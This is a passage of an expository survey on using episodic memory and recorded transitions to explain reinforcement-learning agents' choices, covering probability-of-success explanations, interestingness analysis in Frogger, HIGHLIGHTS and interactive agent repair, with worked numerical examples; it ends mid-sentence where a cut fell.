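# Episodic memory as a source of explanations for reinforcement-learning agents, and its limits in large state spaces

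## Reinforcement learning, stored experience and explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The agent's actions change its surroundings, and it occasionally receives a number, the reward, that marks the result as good or bad. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. A person near a robot trained this way may ask why it turned left, but the trained agent usually stores nothing that would answer the question. One remedy is to record the situations the agent met, the actions it took and how each attempt ended, and to build explanations from this record. Researchers call the record an episodic memory because it preserves particular events, borrowing the psychologists' term for a person's memory of things that happened to them.

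### A robot in six rooms

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, trained a simulated humanoid robot on a task small enough to follow by hand. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two symmetrical routes lead there, each through two of the four rooms in between. Each of these four rooms also has an exit from the level, and the robot cannot return once it leaves. In each room the robot can go through the left door, go through the right door, or stay.

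The robot's state is the room it occupies, and the state space is the set of all possible states, of which there are six here. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a state, the action taken in it, and the reward and next state that followed. An episode is one whole attempt, from room 0 to the table or an exit. In other tasks, a time limit may also end an episode. Reaching the table earns a reward of 1, and leaving the level earns −1.

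The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Most steps in this task earn no reward, so the agent needs to estimate how much reward an action will lead to later. This estimate, the Q-value, is the discounted future reward the agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step it is delayed, and Cruz and colleagues set γ to 0.9. For a robot that never makes a mistake, the Q-value is 1 for the door that opens on the table, 0.9 for the door before it, and 0.81 for the first door, which leads out of room 0.

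The robot does not start with these numbers. It learns them with SARSA, a method whose name lists the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every step it makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and the action just taken, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the value the agent predicted and the value implied by its next step. The learning rate α, 0.3 in this experiment, sets the fraction of this error that each update corrects.

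Suppose all estimates start at zero and the robot reaches the table for the first time through rooms 1 and 3. Only the last step earns a reward, so the estimate for the door from room 3 to the table rises to 0.3 and the others stay at zero. On a second run along the same route, the estimate for the door from room 1 to room 3 rises to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081, and the estimate for the last door rises to 0.51. The estimate for the first door rises only on the third run, to about 0.02. *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramani, 2019) counts this slow backward spread of reward, which also occurs in the closely related method Q-learning, among the reasons such agents need so many trials.

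### What training throws away

SARSA discards each transition after using it to update a value estimate, and the history behind the estimate cannot be recovered from it. In a second version of the task, the robot sometimes misses its intended destination, so the same door can lead either to the table or out of the level. When each outcome has happened once, the door's estimate depends on their order. If the success came first, the estimate goes to 0.3 and then down to −0.09; if the failure came first, it goes to −0.3 and then up to 0.09. The final values have opposite signs, and neither shows that the robot tried the door twice or that one attempt succeeded.

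The values are also on a scale that means little to non-expert users, who interact with the agent but have no training in machine learning. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a robot that says it went left because left has a Q-value of −0.181. The user learns nothing from this number, though it may be the highest value among the available actions. Cruz and colleagues prefer to give a probability of success, the chance that an action ends in reaching the goal.

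After 300 episodes of the noisy version of the task, the right door of room 1 had a Q-value of 0.8166, and the left door, which leads out of the level, had a Q-value of 0.1202. The robot chose by the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/τ), with τ set at 0.25. At those values it would go right about sixteen times as often as left. This account of how the robot chooses is correct and complete, but it doesn't include the episodes in which the robot went left and had to start again, which a user would recognise as the reason for its choice.

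### Kinds of memory

Six rooms and three actions make eighteen Q-values, which fit in a table. There are too many possible camera images for a table, so agents that work from images use a neural network to compute the Q-values. Each training example changes the network's weights slightly. According to Ramani, weights change too slowly to store samples as individual experiences. Researchers can still give general explanations, by working out which parts of an image raised a Q-value or by fitting a simpler model that imitates the network, but they cannot recover a particular experience from the weights.

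Agents of this sort keep raw transitions temporarily in a replay buffer. The algorithm trains on random samples from the buffer because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. Cruz and colleagues used a replay buffer for their second task, in which a robot arm sorts six objects from camera images. It held 128 transitions, enough for about seven faultless runs of 18 steps each. Before learning began, the researchers filled it using 1,000 random actions, enough to fill it almost eight times. Each entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but not the episode's outcome. An engineer could retrieve recent examples from the buffer, but it would be of little help in working out how often a certain move has led to success since training began.

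Recurrent networks have something closer to a working memory: they carry a running summary from one step to the next, which helps when the current observation does not reveal the whole situation. One might use this summary to explain why an agent treats two identical-looking moments differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) cites two works that turn a recurrent policy into a Moore machine, a finite diagram in which every node has a fixed action, so that a person can see what the network keeps track of. But the summary does not store observations as separate items, and according to Ramani, these networks also have trouble learning over long sequences.

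An episodic memory stores particular past experiences so that a person or program can look them up later. Looking up the attempts that passed through room 1, for example, shows which door the robot took on each and where it ended up.

An episodic memory does not necessarily provide any of this, since most episodic memories in reinforcement learning exist to help the agent act. Ramani describes an early design, model-free episodic control, whose lookup table stores only the highest return (total discounted reward) that any episode has obtained from each state and action. A door that led the agent to the table once in ten tries can therefore have the same entry as a door that led there every time. This design suits an agent meant to repeat its best run in a predictable world, but it discards the evidence a person would need to judge how risky the door is.

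### Storing decisions in order to account for them

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, trace programs that explain their own conclusions to the mid-1970s, when Shortliffe and Buchanan discussed explaining an expert system's advice by listing the rules it had applied. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, argued that such listings contain too many implementation details and too little about the domain and the rationale behind the rules.

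His alternative, a system named Debrief, worked with a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, the user could select a statement in the summary, such as that the pilot had started using its weapons, and ask why. Johnson wrote that this requires an episodic memory. Whenever the pilot made a decision that the programmers had marked as explainable, Debrief added it to a list of events and stored whatever had changed in the pilot's picture of the situation since the previous entry. A typical run produced several hundred stored items, compared with more than 6,000 rule firings.

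To answer a question, Debrief restored the stored situation, reran the pilot's decision procedure without the simulator connected, and checked that it produced the same decision. It then removed features one at a time, rerunning the procedure after each removal. If the decision changed, that feature had mattered. Explaining the weapons decision took seven reruns. Two established that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five identified which facts about it were relevant, including that the pilot knew it was hostile. The reruns also showed what the pilot would have done in a slightly different situation, which was to fly towards the other aircraft to close the distance. Debrief kept the results, which sped up its later answers about the same mission. Johnson left it to future experiments to determine how far the results would apply to other missions.

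Debrief could miss the cause when the agent acted because something was absent, unless the programmers had represented the absence explicitly. Johnson showed the explanations to US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reported that they were extremely helpful for validating the agent and building confidence in it. He gave no scores and no comparison with pilots who hadn't seen the explanations, so the evidence is favorable expert opinion rather than a measured effect.

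More than twenty years later, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) set out the same requirement in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a two-page programme for what they called explainable agency. It concerned agents that make plans, carry them out and revise them, and then go through something like a military debriefing. Such an agent should explain the choices it made while planning, report what it did, explain where events departed from the plan, and use terms familiar to people. Langley and colleagues held that it must therefore have an episodic memory of the states, actions and values it considered, its reasons for preferring one alternative to another, the execution, and the anomalies that made it change its plan. They credited Johnson's system and a 2004 one by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso with recording decisions and giving reasons on request, but objected that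 both dealt with agents that react according to built-in knowledge and do not make their own plans. They knew of no system that met all four demands.

Cruz and colleagues name this proposal as the source of their own memory. They describe it as an episodic memory for saving state transitions during learning, and add that nobody had implemented it. That description is somewhat loose. Langley and colleagues wrote about planning and execution and did not mention saving transitions while an agent learns; their one remark on statistical learning is that its popularity has made explanation harder. Cruz and colleagues applied the idea to agents that learn from reward. A planner can store the options it weighed and its grounds for rejecting them, but a SARSA learner has no grounds to store beyond its Q-values, so the record that Cruz and colleagues keep lists states and actions and notes whether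 the episode reached the goal. Explanations from such a record are based on outcomes, whereas Debrief's were based on rerunning the decision.

### Three questions and an ambiguous word

Cruz and colleagues address only why an agent took an action and why it did not take another, the two questions they consider most relevant to non-expert users. DARPA, the US defence research agency, listed the same two questions first in slides for its explainable AI programme, followed by broader questions about how the agent usually behaves, such as when it succeeds and when it fails.

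The three kinds of explanation use the record differently. Answering "Why did you go right?" requires the entries in which the robot was in this room and went right, and a trained agent will have plenty. Answering a why-not question requires entries for the action the agent avoids, which are scarcer the better it has learned to avoid it. Describing usual behaviour requires going through the whole record and deciding what is worth mentioning.

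Two groups use the word "introspection" for nearly opposite procedures. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio use it for a three-level analysis of the agent's past transitions that looks for situations worth showing to a user, which we can call history analysis. Cruz and colleagues use it for a formula that converts a Q-value directly into an estimated probability of success, or Q-value conversion. Q-value conversion is attractive because it doesn't need the record that history analysis requires, and so avoids storage that grows with every episode.

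### Among other methods of explanation

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action. Most work on whole policies does not involve stored experience. Saulières counts 88 works that express the policy in a readable form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, and 49 that make the description of the task readable, compared with 29 that summarise behaviour and 10 that offer visual analysis.

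The taxonomy has no separate category for stored experience at the level of policies or sequences. It groups methods that use stored experience by the kind of explanation they produce. For instance, it lists a 2020 paper by Sequeira and Gervasio under summaries made of short stretches of behaviour, and three papers that look for the states with the greatest effect on training under summaries made of critical states. The work of Cruz and colleagues belongs with explanations of single actions, because of the question it answers. An earlier scheme by Milani and colleagues, which Saulières describes, includes past experiences in a category for explanations that show what led to the agent's behaviour. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, likewise lists the agent's history and influential training data among the things an explanation may have to cover.

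Baier and colleagues also point out that explanation methods borrowed from image classifiers can show which features of a situation influenced a choice, but not how the choice serves the agent's long-term objective. A record of past episodes shows what a choice has led to before, but it does not show which features of the situation mattered unless someone reruns the decision with those features removed, as Johnson did.

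## Computing the chance of success from recorded transitions

If a robot records each move it makes and whether the attempt reached the goal, a program can calculate how often each move has led to success. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) built an explanation method on this calculation in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The method runs alongside ordinary training without changing how the agent learns or acts.

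### Two counts and a division

The program keeps two tables, each with a cell for every pair of a state and an action. T_t counts how many times the agent has taken the action in that state. T_s counts how many of those times fell within an episode that reached the goal. Both tables start at zero and accumulate until training ends. The program also keeps a list, T_List, which it empties at the start of each episode. Cruz and colleagues set out the steps in 2020:

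1. The agent takes an action, and the program adds the state and the action to T_List.
2. The program adds 1 to T_t for that pair.
3. The agent observes the reward and the next state, picks its next action and updates the Q-value.
4. These steps repeat until the agent reaches the goal or fails.
5. If the agent reached the goal, the program goes down T_List and adds 1 to T_s for every pair on it. After a failure it leaves T_s alone.
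6. The program divides one table by the other to get the probability of success for each pair: P_s = T_s / T_t.

Two episodes in the six rooms are enough to try this out. The left door of room 0 leads to room 1, whose right door leads to room 3 and whose left door leads out of the level. In the first episode the robot stays in room 0 twice, goes left, goes right, and then takes the door to the table. In the second it stays once, goes left, and goes left again, which takes it out of the level. The tables now read:

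| State and action | T_t | T_s | P_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0, stay | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Room 0, left | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Room 1, right | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Room 1, left | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Room 3, door to the table | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Staying scores higher than going left, even though the robot did both in each episode, because the method counts every time the robot takes an action. The robot stayed twice in the episode that succeeded and once in the one that failed, so staying scores 2/3. If the method counted each episode only once, staying would score 1/2, the same as going left. For an agent whose policy no longer changes, the two ways of counting give the same answer in the long run, since the robot's chance of success from room 0 doesn't depend on how long it has already waited there. With only a few episodes, the way of counting can affect which action looks better.

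T_List contains no rewards or next states, and the program clears it before the next episode. Only the two counts are left after that, so nobody can look up the particular attempt in which the robot left through room 1. Cruz and colleagues nevertheless give a memory cost that grows with the number of episodes, as if the program kept every list. An action the agent has never tried has a P_s of 0/0, so the program needs to assign it a value by convention. If that value is zero, an untried action looks the same as one that has always failed.

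### Steps to the goal

The 2019 method also outputs the number of transitions to the goal, N_t. The algorithm that Cruz and colleagues printed in 2020 omits N_t, but it is easy to compute from T_List. When an episode succeeds, the program can count the entries from each pair to the end of the list, including the pair itself. In the successful episode above, the left door of room 0 is third in a list of five, so it was three transitions from the table. The two stays were five and four transitions away, an average of 4.5. N_t therefore shows that staying wastes time, although staying has a higher P_s than going left.

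Failed episodes have no distance to the goal, so they cannot be counted in N_t. A door that rarely leads to the goal, but does so quickly when it does, gets a low N_t, so a user would need both N_t and the chance of success to judge it.

In some tasks N_t is the only useful measure. Cruz and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on two grid worlds, in which the agent moves from square to square. One was unbounded and had aversive regions, which count as failure, and the other was bounded. If an agent cannot leave the grid, has nothing harmful to run into and faces no time limit, every episode eventually ends at the goal. T_s then equals T_t everywhere, so every action the agent has tried gets a P_s of 100%, including those that take it in circles.

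### From numbers to sentences

The 2019 grid had three rows and four columns, or the reverse, and the agent could move up, down, left or right. Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, lists all the values for state 0:

| Action | Q-value | P_s |
|---|---|---|
| Down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
| Right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Up | −0.998 | 0% |
| Left | −0.998 | 0% |

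To answer "Why did you choose down?", the program looks up one cell and puts its value into a sentence: the agent chose down because down has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. A why-not question requires two cells. The answer to "Why didn't you go left?" is that left has no chance of success, whereas down has a 73.6% chance, higher than the other actions. Cruz and colleagues did not aim to generate such sentences automatically. In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) apply the method to a task made of several subtasks and suggest generating the sentences by filling in a template.

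The same figures appear in later papers with different labels. In 2020, Cruz and colleagues used −0.181 and 73.6% to illustrate a move to the left. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), Cruz, Young and colleagues redrew the grid as an island for a user survey, placed 73.6% and 65.6% on two different squares, and omitted the minus sign from −0.181. The slides are the better guide because they give figures for all four actions in a single state.

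A percentage does not show how much evidence it is based on. The 0% for going left could come from one failure or from fifty. The Q-value helps here, because if the reward for leaving the grid was −1 and the learning rate was the same as in the six rooms, where leaving the level also earns −1, it would take 17 or 18 failures to reach −0.998. But the user hears only the percentage. The agent could add the count to its explanation ("it failed all 17 times I tried it"), since T_t already contains it.

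### Fifty episodes in six rooms

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 robots on the six-room task for 300 episodes each and averaged the results. After 50 episodes, P_s in room 0 was 48.09% for going left, 70.46% for going right and 64.24% for staying. A robot could therefore explain going right as its first move by saying that this action had the highest probability of finishing the task. In the noisy version, where one move in ten could end in any room within reach, P_s was 68.99% for going left, 51.02% for going right and 58.65% for staying, so the robot would give the same reason for going left.

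Yet the two routes are mirror images, so neither door is better. The robots had practised more on one route and had learned better how to avoid its exits. In the noisy version, Cruz and colleagues likewise attribute the early preference for left to what the robots happened to explore first, not to the noise. The 48.09% therefore reflects both the left door and how little the robot has learned about the route behind it. It can help someone decide whether to let the robot go left today, but it would mislead someone who took it for a fact about the building.

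Staying falls between the other two in both versions, because a robot that stays is still in room 0 and has to go left or right eventually.

The differences did not last. After 300 episodes without noise, all three actions had a P_s near 90%, and with noise they converged at a lower level. A robot asked at that point why it went right could truthfully say only that the other actions were about as likely to succeed. In the first few episodes, every action had a very low P_s because the robots kept walking out of the exits. Cruz and colleagues warn that a robot questioned this early may give a poor or incorrect explanation, even if it is the best its experience allows.

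### An average over every policy the agent has had

T_t and T_s give the earliest attempts in training the same weight as the most recent ones. Suppose an agent takes a certain action once per episode, and succeeds in 10% of its first 50 episodes and 95% of the next 250. It has 5 + 237.5 successes in 300 attempts, so P_s is about 81%, although the agent now succeeds 95% of the time. At that rate, P_s will take another 550 episodes to reach 90%.

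The six-room results probably show a milder form of this lag. P_s for the three actions averaged about 61% after 50 episodes and was near 90% after 300. If the robots visited room 0 about equally often in each episode, they must have succeeded in roughly 96% of the last 250 to raise the average that much. Any lag also affects the evaluation of two other estimates of P_s that need fewer computing resources, because Cruz and colleagues judged them against these lifetime averages.

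Conversely, P_s is too high when an agent's surroundings get worse. If someone locks the door after episode 300 and the agent then fails 50 times in a row, P_s falls only from 81% to 69%.

The wording is part of the problem. During training, 81% of the attempts succeeded, but the template presents this as the action's probability of success, which a listener will take as a forecast. A less reassuring but accurate wording would be "This worked in 81% of my attempts during training."

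Why-not answers suffer more, since they compare an action the agent takes all the time with one it may have given up long ago. To see how large the effect can be, split the same 300 episodes between two doors that open onto the same corridor, so that it makes no difference which one the robot uses. In the first 50 episodes it goes left 30 times and right 20 times. Then it gets into the habit of going right, and goes left only 10 times in the remaining 250. Its success rate is 10% early and 95% late, whichever door it takes. The record then gives:

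- left: (3 + 9.5) / 40 = 31%
- right: (2 + 228) / 260 = 88%

If asked why it did not go left, the robot would cite a gap of 57 percentage points between the chances of success for two equivalent doors. The gap exists only because most of its attempts on the left date from when it was bad at the task. In the six-room experiment, the figures for the two doors did converge, but there the softmax rule kept sending the robots through both. Once an agent settles on one action, its figures for the others stop changing.

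Counting only recent episodes, say the last 50, removes most of the lag but makes the shortage of evidence worse. In the example, the robot would have gone left about twice in that window. A fairer test would have the agent deliberately try the rejected action occasionally late in training. This carries little risk in simulation, but a real robot might have to leave through a door already known to be dangerous.

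Random exploration also lowers the estimated chance of success, even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Muñoz and colleagues trained a simulated spaceship to cross a grid of 100 squares, some of which were black holes. The ship chose its moves by the ε-greedy rule with ε set to 0.7, which normally means taking a random action with probability 0.7 and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. In the first subtask, the ship had to escape from a corner within ten moves, and the only way out was through a square with black holes on its left and right. Even a ship that had learned the route perfectly would move from that square into one of the holes 35% of the time under this rule, so P_s for the move into the square could not settle above 65%. The same ship would get through every time with exploration switched off, which is presumably how users would see it.

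### Explaining by one number and choosing by another

The agent never uses P_s to choose an action, so deleting both tables would not change the robot's behavior. If the robot explains its choice to go right by citing P_s, it gives a reason that played no part in the choice. This is a problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the decision.

In simple tasks, the chance of success is a good way to explain a choice the agent made by Q-value. Suppose that the goal earns 1, failure earns −1, nothing else earns anything, every episode ends in success or failure, and the agent does not discount. The true Q-value of an action is then P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, where P is the chance of success after that action under the agent's present policy. The action with the higher Q-value therefore always has the higher chance of success, and saying "70%" instead of "0.4"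 puts the number the agent used into a form people understand. In state 0 of the 2019 grid and in the early six-room results, the same action has both the highest Q-value and the highest P_s.

The translation fails if any of these conditions is not met, and discounting is the simplest case. Suppose one door always leads to the goal in ten steps, while another gets there in two steps but ends in failure one time in five. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the six rooms, the safe door is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and the risky one is worth 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54, so the agent will prefer the risky door. If the user asks why it did not take the safe one, the template produces the absurd reply that the safe door has a 100% chance of success, whereas the door it took has 80%. The agent actually chose the risky door because discounting gives faster routes higher values, and a program could use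 N_t to explain this.

Penalties other than the one for failure have the same effect. Engineers often add small rewards or penalties to guide learning, such as a penalty for every move, and these count toward the Q-value but not P_s. The 2019 figures may be an example. With the rewards of the six-room task and no discounting, a 73.6% chance of success would correspond to a Q-value of about 0.47, but the recorded value was −0.181. Something besides the chance of success probably affected the Q-value, or else the Q-value and the lifetime average reflected different periods of training.

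The two numbers can also disagree because the program updates them at different speeds. When the robot first reaches the table through rooms 1 and 3, the program credits every step of the route at once, so the left door of room 0 has a P_s of 100% if this was the first attempt. SARSA corrects only the last step, so all three Q-values in room 0 are still zero. On its next attempt, the robot therefore picks among the three actions at random. If it goes left and someone asks why, it will cite the 100% chance of success, even though that figure did not influence its choice.

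After this stage, a trained robot following the softmax rule still chooses randomly and sometimes takes an action with a lower Q-value. The correct answer to "Why did you do that?" is then that it occasionally tries other actions, which no value of P_s can express. To give this answer, the program would have to record, along with the state and action, whether the action had the highest Q-value at the time. This would take one extra bit per entry.

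With that bit and a comparison of the two rankings, the program could at least detect when its usual sentence would be false, and give another reason or none. Cruz and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the chance of success with one another, but their comparisons do not show how often the action with the highest P_s is also the one the agent prefers.

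## Picking out notable situations from an agent's interaction history

An agent can use the two counts behind P_s to answer a question about one action in one state. The history analysis mentioned earlier, from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020), addresses how an agent usually behaves. It extends a version in the workshop paper *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019).

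### What the program records

The program keeps three sets of counts: n(s), the number of visits to each state; n(s, a), which is the same count as T_t; and n(s, a, s′), the number of times each action led to each next state. It divides n(s, a, s′) by n(s, a) to estimate the transition probability, P̂(s′ | s, a). If a door led to room 1 on nine of ten attempts, the estimate is 0.9. The program also uses the Q-values, and takes the highest one in each state as that state's value, V(s).

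None of these counts measures whether an episode succeeded. The analysis uses the learned values to tell good situations from bad ones, so any errors in those values carry over into the analysis.

Sequeira and Gervasio tried the procedure on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps from log to log across a river to reach a lilypad. The agent's state is what it can see in each of four directions, such as a car, a log or water. They trained one well-tuned agent, one that noticed cars from too far away, and one, named fear-water, that lost 10,000 points instead of the usual 200 for dying in the river.

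### Frequent, rare, certain and uncertain

Finding frequent and infrequent situations only requires sorting the states by n(s). For Frogger, Sequeira and Gervasio classed states with 15,000 or more visits as frequent and those with 150 or fewer as infrequent. Of the 348 different states that the well-tuned agent met, 18 were frequent and 8 infrequent.

A state can be rare because the agent has not explored it enough, because the agent learned to avoid it, or because it seldom comes up in the game. The full framework also stores when the agent last visited each state, which helps tell these cases apart. An agent that has not returned to a state since early in training has probably learned to avoid it. Fear-water had 16 states that it had not seen since the first 40% of its history, compared with two for the well-tuned agent.

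To find out how settled the agent's choice is in a given state, the program calculates the evenness of its actions there:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

Here pᵢ is the share of visits on which the agent took action i, and N is the number of available actions. Actions it never took add nothing to the sum. Evenness is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all actions equally often. If it took four actions 8, 1, 1 and 0 times, the nonzero shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.639, and dividing by ln 4 (1.386) gives an evenness of about 0.46.

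In Frogger, a state counted as certain if it scored 0.1 or below and uncertain if it scored 0.85 or above, so this state would be neither. Counts of 98, 1, 1 and 0 would make it certain, and counts of 4, 4, 1 and 1 would make it uncertain. If the agent splits its visits to a state equally between two actions and never tries the other two, the state scores only 0.5. The program would not report it, although a person watching might well want to know about it.

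A low score does not mean that the agent's choice is right. A state scores 0 if the agent makes the same mistake there every time, or if the agent has visited it only once.

### From a low point to a high point

A state is a local minimum if its value is no higher than that of any state the agent has reached from it in one step, and a local maximum if its value is no lower. In the six rooms, a perfectly trained robot's values rise along either route, from 0.81 in room 0 to 1 in the last room before the table. If the value is zero once an episode has ended, room 0 is a minimum and the last room on each route is a maximum. Room 1 is neither, because one door leads to a room with a higher value and the other leads out of the level.

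In Frogger, the well-tuned agent's maxima were situations in which the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. None of the fear-water agent's three maxima involved a lilypad, and its highest value was for standing with water ahead and a car behind. The framework can compare an agent's maxima with the designer's list of goals, and here the comparison showed that the fear-water agent had learned the wrong task from its rewards.

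The program can also look for the likeliest path from a minimum to a maximum. It treats the states as points in a network and the observed transitions as links, then searches the network with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. The probability of a path should be the product, over its steps, of the chance that the agent takes the action and the chance that the action leads to the next state:

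p = ∏ π̂(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P̂(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

π̂ is the share of visits to a state on which the agent took a given action. Suppose the robot goes left in 60% of its visits to room 0 and right in 80% of its visits to room 1, and each door works 90% of the time. The two steps have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the path has a probability of 0.54 × 0.72 ≈ 0.39.

The accepted manuscript has a summation sign in this formula instead of a product sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the sum here would be 1.26, which cannot be a probability, and adding steps to a path would make it look more likely. Dijkstra's algorithm adds up link lengths, but if each link's length is −ln of its probability, the shortest path is also the one with the highest product of probabilities.

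If there are several maxima, the program picks the one with the highest p × V. In the six rooms, both maxima have a value of 1, so it would choose the more likely route. The rule only makes sense for positive values, because if every maximum had the same negative value, it would choose the least likely path.

### Short clips instead of whole games

The well-tuned agent's 2,000 test games averaged 288 steps each. Sequeira and Gervasio's clips show 21 steps in about five seconds, and at that speed all the games would take 38 hours to watch. The program therefore limits a summary to k clips of l steps each, with the notable moment in the middle of each clip. With k = 4 and l = 21, a summary lasts about 20 seconds. A path from a minimum to a maximum is shown as a single clip of up to 80 steps. The clips fade in and out because in early trials viewers sometimes couldn't tell which moment they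 were supposed to notice.

The program ranks candidates in each category by how extreme they are, so a summary of frequent situations starts with the most frequent state. Ranking alone could fill the summary with versions of the same event. To avoid this, when the program already has k clips and finds another candidate, it considers every set that leaves out one of the k + 1 clips. It multiplies the largest distance between any two clips in each set by the smallest, and keeps the set with the highest product.

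Suppose the program may keep three clips and has four candidates, with game scores of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If it drops the second, the largest distance between the remaining clips is 1 and the smallest is 0.5, so their product is 0.5. Dropping the first gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the other two options give 0.1 or less. The program drops the second clip, which nearly duplicates the first, because that leaves the largest product.

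The choice of clips depends on how the distance between situations is measured. Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score because they wanted clips from various stages of the game. By this measure, two identical crossings count as different if they happen at different scores, and a near miss on the road counts as a duplicate of a fall into the river if both happen at the same score.

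Sequeira and Gervasio caution in a footnote that the notable situations and the clips are not explanations. Both let a user interpret the agent's behaviour by watching it at relevant moments. A clip of a frog hesitating at the river does not show why it hesitates, and the program does not diagnose faults or recommend remedies. However, Sequeira and Gervasio call the clips "visual explanations" in the abstract on the website of their employer, SRI International.

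### Recording during training or afterwards

The user decides when to start recording. A record made after training describes the finished agent, while one made during training also covers the difficulties it had while learning. Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games for each agent and analysed them together.

A record that starts only after training would miss why Fear-water avoids the river. The agent never died there in its 2,000 test games because it had learned to stay out of the water. A record of those games alone would show it waiting on the grass until a car hit it or time ran out, but not the penalties that made it avoid the river. Training data also show where the agent's predictions were furthest off, which identifies the situations that were hard to learn.

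Combining the two periods causes a problem similar to the lag in P_s. If an agent tried every action in a state early on and later settled on one, that state can still get a high evenness score. Sequeira and Gervasio accept this as a way to find situations that were hard to learn, and mention that one could instead calculate evenness from the final policy or the Q-values.

The clips came only from test games, so that viewers would not mistake random exploration during training for a lasting weakness. A situation that the agent met in training but never enters again therefore cannot appear in a clip, even if it explains a great deal about the agent's behavior.

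### Selecting states by what is at stake

The idea of summarising behaviour in short clips came from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018 and tested on agents playing Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS picks the states with the largest gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, where a wrong action could reduce the expected return the most. It requires only the Q-values and recordings of the agent's games, not visit counts.

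The two methods would pick different rooms from the six. For the perfectly trained robot, both doors of room 0 have a Q-value of 0.81 and staying has 0.73, a gap of 0.08. In room 1, the right door has a Q-value of 0.9 and the exit has −1, a gap of 1.9. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore show room 1, where a mistake ends the attempt, and ignore room 0. The search for minima and maxima would instead show room 0 and ignore room 1.

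A large gap between Q-values can also come from lack of experience. Two of the Frogger agents started with every Q-value at 5,000 to encourage exploration. If such an agent tried one action in a state, did badly and never tried the others, their Q-values would still be 5,000 and the state would look critical. A low visit count would help identify such states.

Sequeira and Gervasio object that selecting situations by importance tends to show an agent at its best, whereas uncertain situations and minima in estimated value show where it may need help. But in their user study, showing only clips of bad moments also misled viewers.

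### Questioning an agent and correcting it

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) extends the 2019 workshop version into a system that answers questions. The user watches an agent play a clone of *Super Mario Bros.*, pauses the game, goes back to the moment in question, and asks why the agent acted as it did or why it did not take a different action.

The program builds its answer from three calculations. It collects the states whose value is within 5% of the current state's and names the two features that appear most often among them, such as the distance to the nearest enemy. It looks up the estimated probability that the action leads to a bad state and expresses it in words, with anything above 0.9 described as "certain". It then simulates the next two seconds of play to find which part of the reward the agent collects most of, and reports that part as the agent's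 current goal.

For a "why" question, the method compares the chosen action with the second-best one. For a "why not" question, it compares the chosen action with the one the user named, and also searches for a change in the situation that would make the agent take the user's action. This search resembles the reruns in Johnson's Debrief, and is better evidence of what affected the decision than a list of common features, which may not have influenced the decision.

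In one test, the agent kept running into enemies when there were coins overhead. The program's explanation was that running right was certain to be safe and served the goal of making progress. This was false but useful, because it showed that the agent's estimate of the danger was wrong. The agent had trained on a different level and had not encountered this situation.

The user can correct the agent by editing the explanation, for example by changing the action to a jump and the goal to killing an enemy. The program then sets up a small practice area that matches the features in the explanation. Each practice run begins with the user's action. After that, the agent mostly follows its existing policy, with a 20% chance of a random move that rises by five percentage points after each failure. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the user's goal. After three successes, the program computes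 a new policy from this practice and applies it in every state with the same features. The process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning, eight of them from computer science, used the system to repair an agent that failed at three points in a level. Twelve got the agent to the end of the level, and the three repairs took 25 minutes on average. Eight could make all the changes they wanted. For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight agents with altered rewards, taking three to seven hours for each agent. Six of these agents overcame two of the three problems, and the other two overcame none.

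This is good evidence that the repair method is fast, but weaker evidence that the explanations help, because no group made repairs without them. A repair applies wherever the same features occur, so it can affect situations it wasn't meant for, and two repairs with conflicting goals can interfere with each other.

### When a neural network replaces the tables

For agents that use neural networks instead of tables, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis, and Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, developed it into a software toolkit. The toolkit runs a trained agent many times and reads off the outputs of its neural networks at every step. Most of the earlier measures have a counterpart:

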